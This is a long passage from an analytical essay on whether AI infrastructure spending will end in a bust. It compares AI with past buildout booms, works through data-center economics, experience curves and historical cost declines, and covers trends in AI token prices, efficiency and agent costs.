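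Accounts differ on what happened to the fiber afterwards. Communications of the ACM reported that companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the following decade and that much of the old capacity was still unlit. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that the world's networks eventually used all of it. Both could be true at different dates, but the demand for the spare capacity came too late for the original shareholders.

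### Gildea's study of 200 buildout booms

The railway and fiber booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often such booms fail. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that, of nearly 800 technologies studied, about 200 had booms that needed a physical buildout, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

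The study's busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Bicycles and reactors both work, so the study's results show what happened to investors but are little evidence of whether a technology was any good.

The three-in-four figure depends on which buildouts count as booms. Newspapers and historians pay more attention to an industry that crashed than to one that grew quietly. If 150 of the 200 booms went bust, but the search missed another 100 that didn't, the real rate would be 50%. Hindsight could also affect the coding, since someone who knows that an industry crashed will more readily conclude that it built too much. And some of the booms probably ended in the same market-wide crash, so they are not 200 independent cases.

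Other counts give a rough check. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study that found bubbles in 37 of 51 innovations (73%), though it presumably includes many of the same technologies as the earlier count. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found crashes after 21 of 40 run-ups in share prices, about half. They chose their cases by a fixed price rule, which leaves less room for hindsight. A starting estimate of 50% to 75% seems reasonable for the chance that a boom like AI ends in a crash.

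In Warren and Gildea's comparison, AI shares two traits with the past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and construction is being funded with outside money, much of it debt. Companies in the past busts also built before they had paying customers, which AI companies so far have not done.

How much this should change the estimate depends on how common each trait was among the booms that did not go bust. If, to use invented numbers, a quarter of the busts and three quarters of the survivors had enough paying customers at this stage, finding that AI has enough would lower the probability of a bust from 75% to 50%. If debt was also common among the survivors, AI's debt should hardly change the estimate.

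### What companies are spending on AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

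Fortune (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3% of American GDP, once Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and some start-ups are included. A chart in Parekh's newsletter post *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026) puts it at 3.6%, compared with peaks of 2.2% for American railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecom boom. On either estimate, AI spending is larger relative to the economy than the telecom boom was, but smaller than the British railway mania.

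Until recently the big companies could pay for all this spending out of their profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the past year from $209 billion the year before. For Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter.

The rest has to come from savings, borrowing or new shares. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $250 billion of debt in fiscal 2026 and $420 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The 2026 figure is about a third of what the four plan to spend, so most of the money still comes from their existing businesses. That makes them much safer than the telecom start-ups of 1999. Wachter and Wachter nevertheless warn in *What Investment Data Implies about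 the AI Transition* (2026) that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow in line with the spending.

Companies have also promised to spend a great deal more. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion of its own, Nolan reports, mostly for computing and infrastructure. (Adding the two would count some of the same computers twice, because Anthropic rents from Google.)

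Anthropic's computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If they fall due evenly over eight years, it will owe $112 billion a year. To cover that while still spending 58% of its revenue on computing, it would need about $193 billion of revenue a year, nearly three times its current rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so this is conceivable, but its customers could leave long before its computing contracts end.

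### Lenders become more cautious

Borrowing for AI became harder in the autumn of 2026. Parekh's chart shows worldwide AI debt issuance falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, though such monthly figures vary widely. On 9 November Reuters reported that some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with a guarantee from a company such as Google or Anthropic. Banks had been eager to lend a few weeks earlier.

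Investors wanted more interest even from the strongest borrowers. The extra yield on ten-year bonds from the big cloud companies had risen by about 0.5 percentage points since January, compared with 0.2 points for creditworthy industrial companies outside AI. Weaker borrowers had more trouble. Nebius, which rents out AI computers, dropped a plan to sell high-yield bonds and took a $3.5 billion secured loan instead.

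CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company building a data center for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest on its bonds and still sold them at a discount, according to Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026). The article points out that there is little reason to build a project expected to return 12% if the loan costs nearly as much.

Tighter credit is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem. One reason lenders gave Reuters was that they already held as much AI debt as they wanted. A bank can think a data center will do well and still not want a tenth of its loans to depend on data centers. The largest companies also raised tens of billions of dollars during the squeeze, in a single week of late October, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. But railway and telecom companies failed when they could no longer borrow, so tighter credit makes a bust more likely, whatever the lenders'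 reasons.

### What a data center has to earn

To see whether a data center pays back, we can convert its price into a yearly cost and compare that with its revenue. The yearly cost of an asset with price P, lifetime n years and interest rate r is

yearly cost = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This is the formula for a mortgage payment. It gives the fixed yearly payment that would repay the asset's price, with interest, by the time the asset is worthless.

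Consider a hypothetical $10 billion data center, with $6.5 billion spent on computers and $3.5 billion on the building. This split matches Google's technical investment in the third quarter, about 65% of which went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. I also assume that the building lasts 20 years, financing costs 8% a year, and the site uses 200 megawatts around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff and repairs are assumed to cost $160 million a year, and revenue is assumed to be $2.95 billion a year.

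| Yearly cost | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $1,406 million | $2,522 million |
| Building | $356 million | $356 million |
| Electricity | $140 million | $140 million |
| Staff and repairs | $160 million | $160 million |
| Total | $2,062 million | $3,178 million |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 143% | 93% |

The data center makes its owner a good profit if the chips last six years but loses money if they last three. The chips' lifespan matters far more here than electricity, which gets a lot of public attention.

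Google assumes in its accounts that servers generally last six years. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its assumed life, so assuming a longer life raises the profits it reports now. If this owner also assumed six years but its chips became worthless after three, half of their price, $3.25 billion, would still be on the books as an asset.

Chips rarely wear out that quickly. The bigger threat is newer chips that do the same work for less, which lowers the rent on old ones. If rent falls by 30% a year, six years of rent add up to only 2.9 times the first year's. A chip that lasts six years would then earn about as much as one that lasts three years at a steady rent. A shortage is supporting rents for now, as Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals suggest, but rents could drop quickly if the shortage ended.

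This data center could also lose 90% of its revenue and stay open. Once it is built, running it costs only $300 million a year, so its owner loses less by staying open than by closing as long as revenue is above that. Customers would still have their service, as they did after the railway and fiber crashes.

AI's builders have less time than the railways did for demand to catch up. Railway track from 1847 was still useful when traffic caught up in the 1850s, and fiber laid in 1999 could sit unused for ten years and still serve a customer. Chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete long before 2036. The buildings and power connections would still be worth something, but about two thirds of Google's capital spending goes on the hardware that ages fastest.

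### The growth needed to cover what is coming

I chose the revenue in the example so that the result would match a published estimate. Exponential View, the newsletter that published Gildea's results, estimates that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers in service today.

 If that estimate rests on six-year chips and costs like these, three-year chips would push the coverage below 100%.

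The estimate also leaves out everything still under construction. A similar calculation in 1845, when established lines were doing well, would have made railways look more profitable than they were. The York & North Midland had paid dividends of 10% for some years before the new lines opened and its shares collapsed.

Warren and Gildea recognise this, and estimate that revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. That means 2.7 times today's revenue by the end of 2028. Here is the share of costs that revenue would cover at other growth rates:

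| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times today's | 63% |
| 40% | 2.0 times | 73% |
| 64% | 2.7 times | 100% |
| 100% | 4.0 times | 149% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, far faster than the 64% a year that the industry needs. Amazon, however, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Amazon's AI revenue may grow faster than that, since its cloud business also includes a lot of ordinary computing, but the forecast shows that 64% is not a safe assumption for the whole industry.

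Storm, an economist who expects the bubble to burst, argues that the $5 trillion planned for data centers between 2026 and 2030 will not pay off because the cost of running AI models will keep rising faster than revenue. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are evidence against this, but another year of accounts would be much better evidence than either side has now.

Companies can still cancel some orders for chips they have not received. Canceling would reduce the growth they need and could spare them the worst of a glut, but Nvidia and the other suppliers would then bear much of the loss.

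## Falling unit costs as a sign of real progress

Newer chips that do the same work for less money can ruin the owner of a data center full of old ones, but they are a good sign for the technology. A company can keep making a service cheaper only by finding ways to use less labour, material or energy. Enthusiasm alone doesn't achieve that, and a rush of investors often raises costs at first because companies compete for the same engineers and equipment.

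A seller can make costs appear to fall by cutting prices and accepting losses, but this gets harder every year. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide, and the seller cuts the price by 20% a year without lowering its costs. After ten years the price is $1.07, and the seller loses $8.93 on every sale. Low prices also attract customers, which increases the total loss. Investors might cover these losses for two or three years, but probably not for ten.

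### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what it cost to build airplanes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he looked only at repeated manufacture of a fixed design, which became cheaper as workers gained experience and got better tools. Researchers have since applied his formula to many other products, and call it the experience curve or Wright's law:

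C(x) = C₁ × x^−b

Here x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b controls how quickly costs fall. To see what happens when total output doubles, divide the cost at 2x by the cost at x:

C(2x) / C(x) = (2x)^−b / x^−b = 2^−b

The x cancels out, so every doubling lowers the cost by the same percentage, whether output goes from 10 to 20 units or from one million to two million. That percentage, 1 − 2^−b, is the learning rate. If b is 0.32, then 2^−b is about 0.80, and each doubling makes a unit 20% cheaper. Here is the result for a product whose first unit costs $1,000:

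| Units made so far | Cost of a unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $479 |
| 100 | $229 |
| 1,000 | $110 |
| 1,000,000 | $12 |

Early savings come quickly, but later ones require much more production. A factory that makes 1,000 units a year doubles its cumulative output in the second year. The next doubling takes two more years, and the one after that takes four.

If Wright's law holds, a boom can itself make a technology cheaper because investors pay for more production, and the reduction in cost is real even if those investors lose their money.

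People can easily apply the formula too early. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of magnets and other parts for fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built commercially. This is sensible for planning, but the learning rate in such a projection is assumed, so it isn't evidence of progress.

### Moore's law and Sahal's point

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. The pace later slowed to a doubling every two years, as *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

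C(t) = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Here t is the time in years, C₀ is the cost at the start, and m is the rate of decline. Costs depend on production in Wright's law and only on time in Moore's law. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology. Under Wright's law a subsidy would lower costs by raising output, while under Moore's law the government could wait for costs to fall without one.

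The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice, for a reason that a researcher named Sahal pointed out. Suppose total output grows exponentially, so that x = x₀ × e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/x₀) / g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. If total output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by about 10.5% every year. A chart of the costs would fit both laws perfectly.

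The predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law differ only if output stops growing exponentially. If yearly output in this example levels off, the cost still falls by 20% every two years under Moore's law, while under Wright's law the next 20% fall takes nearly three years and the one after that nearly six. A boom that ended in a long production slump would therefore be a good test of the two laws, but such slumps are rare in the data researchers have collected.

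### How well the two laws forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind.

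They also found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured values of b were close to Sahal's m/g. One of the six laws, which combined the effects of time and production, fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A long fall in costs is therefore good evidence that a technology is improving, but weak evidence that spending on it caused the improvement.

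Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. Using data on solar power costs up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth in errors by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

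log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. In this model a bad year does lasting damage, because the next year's change starts from the higher cost. The typical error in a forecast of log cost is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of the yearly noise, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the square root comes from luck, which accumulates. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. For solar panels K is about 0.15, which gives these typical errors:

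| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong by a factor of 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A short record is almost as good as a long one for next year's cost, but much worse for the cost in twenty years. (The price record of large language models is only slightly longer than five years.)

Farmer and Lafond checked their model against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The figures in the table are therefore somewhat optimistic.

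The technologies that improved fastest were also the hardest to forecast. The cost of milk in the United States fell steadily by about 2% a year. The cost of a transistor fell by 39% a year and that of DNA sequencing by 57%, but much less steadily. Slow declines in cost, like those of milk and beer, are ordinary, so a decline supports the claim that a boom rests on unusual progress only if it is much faster.

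### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The cost of electricity from new American reactors roughly doubled or tripled over the period they show, and for several decades experts underestimated it by a factor of about three. In South Korea, which built a series of similar reactors, construction costs appear to have fallen, as Wright's law would predict for a repeated design.

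Solar panels and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,300, while nuclear power became more expensive. Nobody in 1960 could have predicted this difference just from the fact that both technologies were new.

Coal costs about as much as it did in 1890 after adjusting for inflation, yet it has powered much of the world's industry since then. A technology can therefore be useful even if its cost stays flat, though a flat cost weakens any forecast that depends on the technology becoming much cheaper.

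### How cost records can mislead

Researchers can study only technologies that left a record. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data without a gap, so a product that disappeared after four years could not be included. Farmer and Lafond's tests left out technologies that had not clearly improved. Their results are good evidence that costs which are already falling tend to keep falling, but they don't show how often a new technology starts to get cheaper. Someone who picks the transistor as a model for a new product is choosing a technology already known to have succeeded.

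Prices can fall without better technology if sellers accept losses or buy a bankrupt company's assets cheaply. Two checks are whether the sellers make a profit and whether prices keep falling after the weakest sellers have left the market.

Changes in quality can make falling unit costs understate or exaggerate progress. Televisions improved enormously while their prices fell, so the drop in price understates how much the technology advanced. Cleaner and safer power stations cost more to build, so some of the rise in nuclear costs paid for a better product. But a company can also make a service look cheaper by quietly making it worse.

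The mistake that matters most for AI is to confuse a cheaper input with a cheaper result. The cost of a result is

cost of result = price of input × amount of input needed

If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a task needs ten times as much of it, the task costs the same. Most results also need several inputs, which may not get cheaper together. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, warns that different components can get cheaper in different ways, and that a single experience curve hides this.

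Suppose solar panels make up half the cost of an installation and become 20% cheaper with each doubling of output, while all other costs stay the same. After ten doublings, the panels cost 11% of their original price, but the installation still costs 55% of what it did at first, and further progress in panels could save very little.

### Cheap computers and costly answers in the 1960s

Computing became much cheaper during the first AI boom. The IBM 7090, a large scientific computer introduced in 1959, cost about $2.9 million and did around 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. The CDC 6600 of 1964 could do up to three million. Even at three times the price, each operation would have been about ten times cheaper than five years earlier.

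General problem solving did not get cheaper in the same way, because the methods of the time needed exponentially more computing as problems grew. Many real problems had no cost to track because no program could solve them.

ALPAC's 1966 comparison found that edited machine translations cost more than human ones. Cheaper computers could do little to change this while people still had to correct the output. An investor who followed only the price of computing would have seen great progress but learned almost nothing about the price of a usable translation.

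### Why XCON stayed expensive

In the 1980s, companies could buy a tool for building expert systems for a few hundred dollars, but keeping a large system up to date was expensive. XCON, which configured DEC's computer orders, had about 6,200 rules by the late 1980s. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of the rules changed, DEC had to revise about 2,500 to 3,100 of them a year, or ten to twelve every working day.

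Changing one rule could also affect others. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) says that XCON performed satisfactorily but was such a "nightmare" to maintain that DEC developed a new programming language for it. Part of the trouble was that programmers often could not tell what a particular rule was supposed to do.

XCON shows why experience does not always lower costs. Wright's law holds if people can keep using what they learn, as a factory does when it finds a faster way to attach a wing. Much of what DEC's staff taught XCON went out of date within a year or two because the company had changed its products, so they had to do similar work again. Cheaper computers helped only a little because people did most of this work.

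Better methods could reduce the work. The 1993 paper describes a system that AT&T built for ordering telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as quickly as DEC's computers. Its engineers kept the product knowledge in one place, in a language that automatically caught many contradictions, and found it much easier to update. But they were describing their own system and gave no yearly costs, so it is unclear whether the cost of upkeep fell steadily or the work just became easier.

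### Internet transit through the crash

The cost record of the internet is far better. Internet transit is the wholesale service of carrying a network's traffic to and from the rest of the internet, and sellers charge for it by the megabit per second (Mbps) of capacity. A megabit in 2003 was the same as a megabit in 1998, so changes in quality are less of a problem than with televisions. DrPeering's *Internet Transit Pricing Historical And Projected* gives these American prices:

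| Year | Price per Mbps |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $1,200 |
| 2000 | $675 |
| 2003 | $120 |
| 2010 | $5 |

The price fell by about 25% a year before the crash, 44% a year from 2000 to 2003, and 36% a year over the next seven years. We would expect prices to fall faster during the crash, when sellers were desperate and new owners had bought networks cheaply. But if bankruptcies had been the only cause, prices should have levelled off or risen once the surplus shrank. Instead they kept falling, and TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) puts the price in major American and European cities at $0.08, about 1/15,000 of the 1998 price.

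The exact figures are uncertain. DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* acknowledges that people in the industry dispute them, because contracts are often confidential and services vary. Prices also depend on the size of the order. Still, such errors could hardly account for a several-thousandfold fall.

The same falling prices help explain why investors did so badly. If traffic doubles in a year and the price falls by 44%, revenue grows by only 12%. DrPeering's *Why do Internet Transit Prices Drop?* explains that sellers who refused to cut prices lost business.

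### Bitcoin's efficient machines

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record. They make random guesses until one produces a number below a target, and the winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the target so that a block still takes ten minutes on average. If miners together make twice as many guesses a second, the adjustment makes each guess half as likely to win.

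Specialised Bitcoin mining machines have become about 670 times more energy-efficient. An early model used 9,090 joules per trillion guesses, while a 2024 model uses 13.5, according to Digital Mining Solutions' industry newsletter, *Efficiency Trends in Bitcoin Mining*. Neumueller (2023) points out in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that the gains have slowed since 2020 as chips approach physical limits.

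More efficient mining did not make Bitcoin transactions cheaper to process. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that the energy needed for a trillion guesses fell from just over 60 joules at the start of 2021 to 23.7 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the number of guesses per second rose by 455%, so the network used more than twice as much electricity while still handling only about seven transactions a second.

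By the end of 2024, Bitcoin was using electricity at a rate of 183 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At seven transactions a second, that is more than 800 kilowatt-hours per transaction, or roughly what an American home uses in a month. This is an average, and adding one more transaction to a block would use almost no extra power.

Bitcoin's electricity use helps secure the network, as its supporters can reply. To rewrite recent transactions, an attacker would need more computing power than all the honest miners together, and Cambridge Judge Business School estimates that the machines alone would cost $11 billion. But more efficient machines don't necessarily make an attack more expensive, because attackers can buy them too. If the number of guesses rises fivefold because each guess has become five times cheaper, an attack costs about the same as before.

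Other networks did make transactions cheaper. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. On newer networks such as Solana, a simple transfer usually costs less than a cent, while a Bitcoin transaction often costs a dollar or more. Solana's low fees don't cover the full cost of running the network, which also subsidizes its operators with newly created coins. Even so, these networks can process a transfer with far less electricity than Bitcoin, which is real technical progress.

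## What AI capability has cost since 2020

Developers charge for language models by the token, which averages a little less than one English word. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or nearly threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within each class of model, halving about every 13 months in the cheapest class and about every 19 months in the middle class.

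A token is only an input, though, and one model may need far more of them than another to do the same job. People who say that AI is getting cheaper, or more expensive, may mean any of three things:

- the price per token
- the price of a fixed result, such as the score GPT-4 got on a science test in 2023
- the cost of the best result that any model can currently produce

The first two have fallen quickly, while the third has often risen.

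### The price of a fixed score

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a fixed score was falling. It took the scores of well-known models on six tests, looked for cheaper models that later matched them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the prices. These are the models that successively lowered the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
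|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to Phi 4, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Almost none of the fall came in the last seven months.

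Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fell ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score. The highest estimates come from short periods. Matching GPT-4o's science score cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. That is a 63-fold fall in seven months, and Epoch AI's trend line for the period gives an annual rate of nearly 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

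These estimates also don't account for how many tokens each model uses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, which gives the cost of running the whole test. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
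| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The programming estimate rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price. The science and mathematics estimates are much firmer, but they cover only the best-value models, because Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. With those models included, the annual falls were 3.8-fold for science and 7-fold for mathematics. Prices fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

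Newer evidence is thin. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still takes its price trend from Gundlach and colleagues. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, gives one example of falling token use. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting got the same score with 5 million. Even at three times the price per token, the second run would have cost about a third as much.

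### Why the price fell

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate cheaper technology from thinner profits. Anyone can download and run such a model, so the companies that offer it compete on price and can't charge much more than their costs. If open-weight prices fall 4.6-fold while prices in general fall 5.3-fold, the difference probably comes from shrinking margins on the other models. Hardware costs had been falling by about 30% a year, and the researchers attribute whatever is left to better algorithms. Multiplying the three factors gives the total:

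| | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Better algorithms" here includes better training data, smaller models, and designs that use only part of the model for each token. It also includes anything the researchers could not measure, such as hosting companies keeping their chips busier or accepting lower profits on open-weight models, so the true share of algorithms could be smaller. Even without this problem, the confidence interval for the science figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

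Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of smaller models on prices from other causes, but one comparison suggests that it is large. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored higher on a general knowledge test and cost $0.08 per million tokens, a 750-fold fall in price. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so size alone would account for a factor of about 58. Hardware, margins and everything else would account for the remaining factor of about 13. The venture capital firm a16z attributes much of the improvement in small models to training them on far more text than researchers had thought worthwhile.

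### Doing more with each training run

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model. Researchers measure this by counting the arithmetic operations it takes to reach a given level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the operations needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

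For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold a year. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

capability = k × log(training operations) + b

Here k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with methods that much better can reach the same capability with fewer operations, by a factor of

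e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold saving is very sensitive to k, which comes from only three families of four models each. One family had a k of about 0.12, which would give a 12-fold saving with the same rise in b. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving a year, so sixfold is a very imprecise central guess.

There may be no single rate of efficiency improvement. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times more efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times more efficient. Measured progress therefore depends on the size of the run being studied.

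Outsiders also have to guess how many operations the leading companies use, and their guesses have apparently been too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one group of Claude models. If a model in that group took 10^26, an analyst using that guess would credit extra computing with a threefold gain that came from better methods.

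This is less clearly true of other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals but says it cannot see their data (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

Even when a training run is small, AI is not cheap to develop. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million, and ten such runs cost $1.4 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was several times what it spent on answering customers' requests. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments, including those that produce better algorithms. This fits Kaplan's view that computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

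### How the bill can rise while prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The exact rates are imprecise because each test had only five to seven record-holders, but the direction is plausible, since the newest models are often larger and reason for longer before answering. On one reasoning test in 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its best score.

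Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more. Scores on the science test improved only about half as fast when the cost of running it was held fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

Agents push bills up further, because they may call a model hundreds of times during a job. Here is an invented example of a company that moves from asking a chatbot for short pieces of code to giving an agent whole projects:

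| | Chatbot, 2024 | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per task | 50,000 | 20 million |
| Bill per task | $0.50 | $40 |
| Time a person would need | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| Cost of that person at $120 an hour | $30 | $1,200 |
| AI bill as a share of human cost | 1.7% | 3.3% |

Although the token price fell by 80%, the bill for each task rose 80-fold. The old 15-minute task would now cost 10 cents. The finance department will mostly notice the larger bill, but the company is getting far more for its money.

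### AI's hourly wage

Whether AI can replace paid work depends on the last row of that table. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates an hourly wage for AI agents. He divides the cost of attempting a task at the limit of a model's ability by the time a person would need to do it. If a model spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its wage is $10 an hour.

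Ord read the costs off METR's chart of how a model's time horizon grows with spending. At first, a little extra spending lengthens the horizon a lot, but eventually the curve flattens. At their most economical points, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, they cost much more. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour for a 50% chance of success.

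Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continued, METR's trend would show when AI could first do a task, but the price would become reasonable only some time later. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older, more expensive model.

METR's records of individual attempts give a much lower figure. When recent models succeeded at tasks close to their 50% horizon, the attempts typically cost about 3% as much as human labour, and that share did not rise between model generations. Horizons doubled about every three months even when only successes costing less than 1/32 of human labour were counted.

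The two results differ mainly because Ord divides a spending limit by the model's horizon. The limit applies to every task in METR's set, and a model reaches its full horizon partly by succeeding at tasks several times longer than that horizon. The limit has to be high enough for those long tasks, so dividing it by the shorter horizon makes the hourly cost too high. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it completed a task of one to two hours, though it needed a limit of at least $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The low figure is therefore the better guide to the cost of a successful task.

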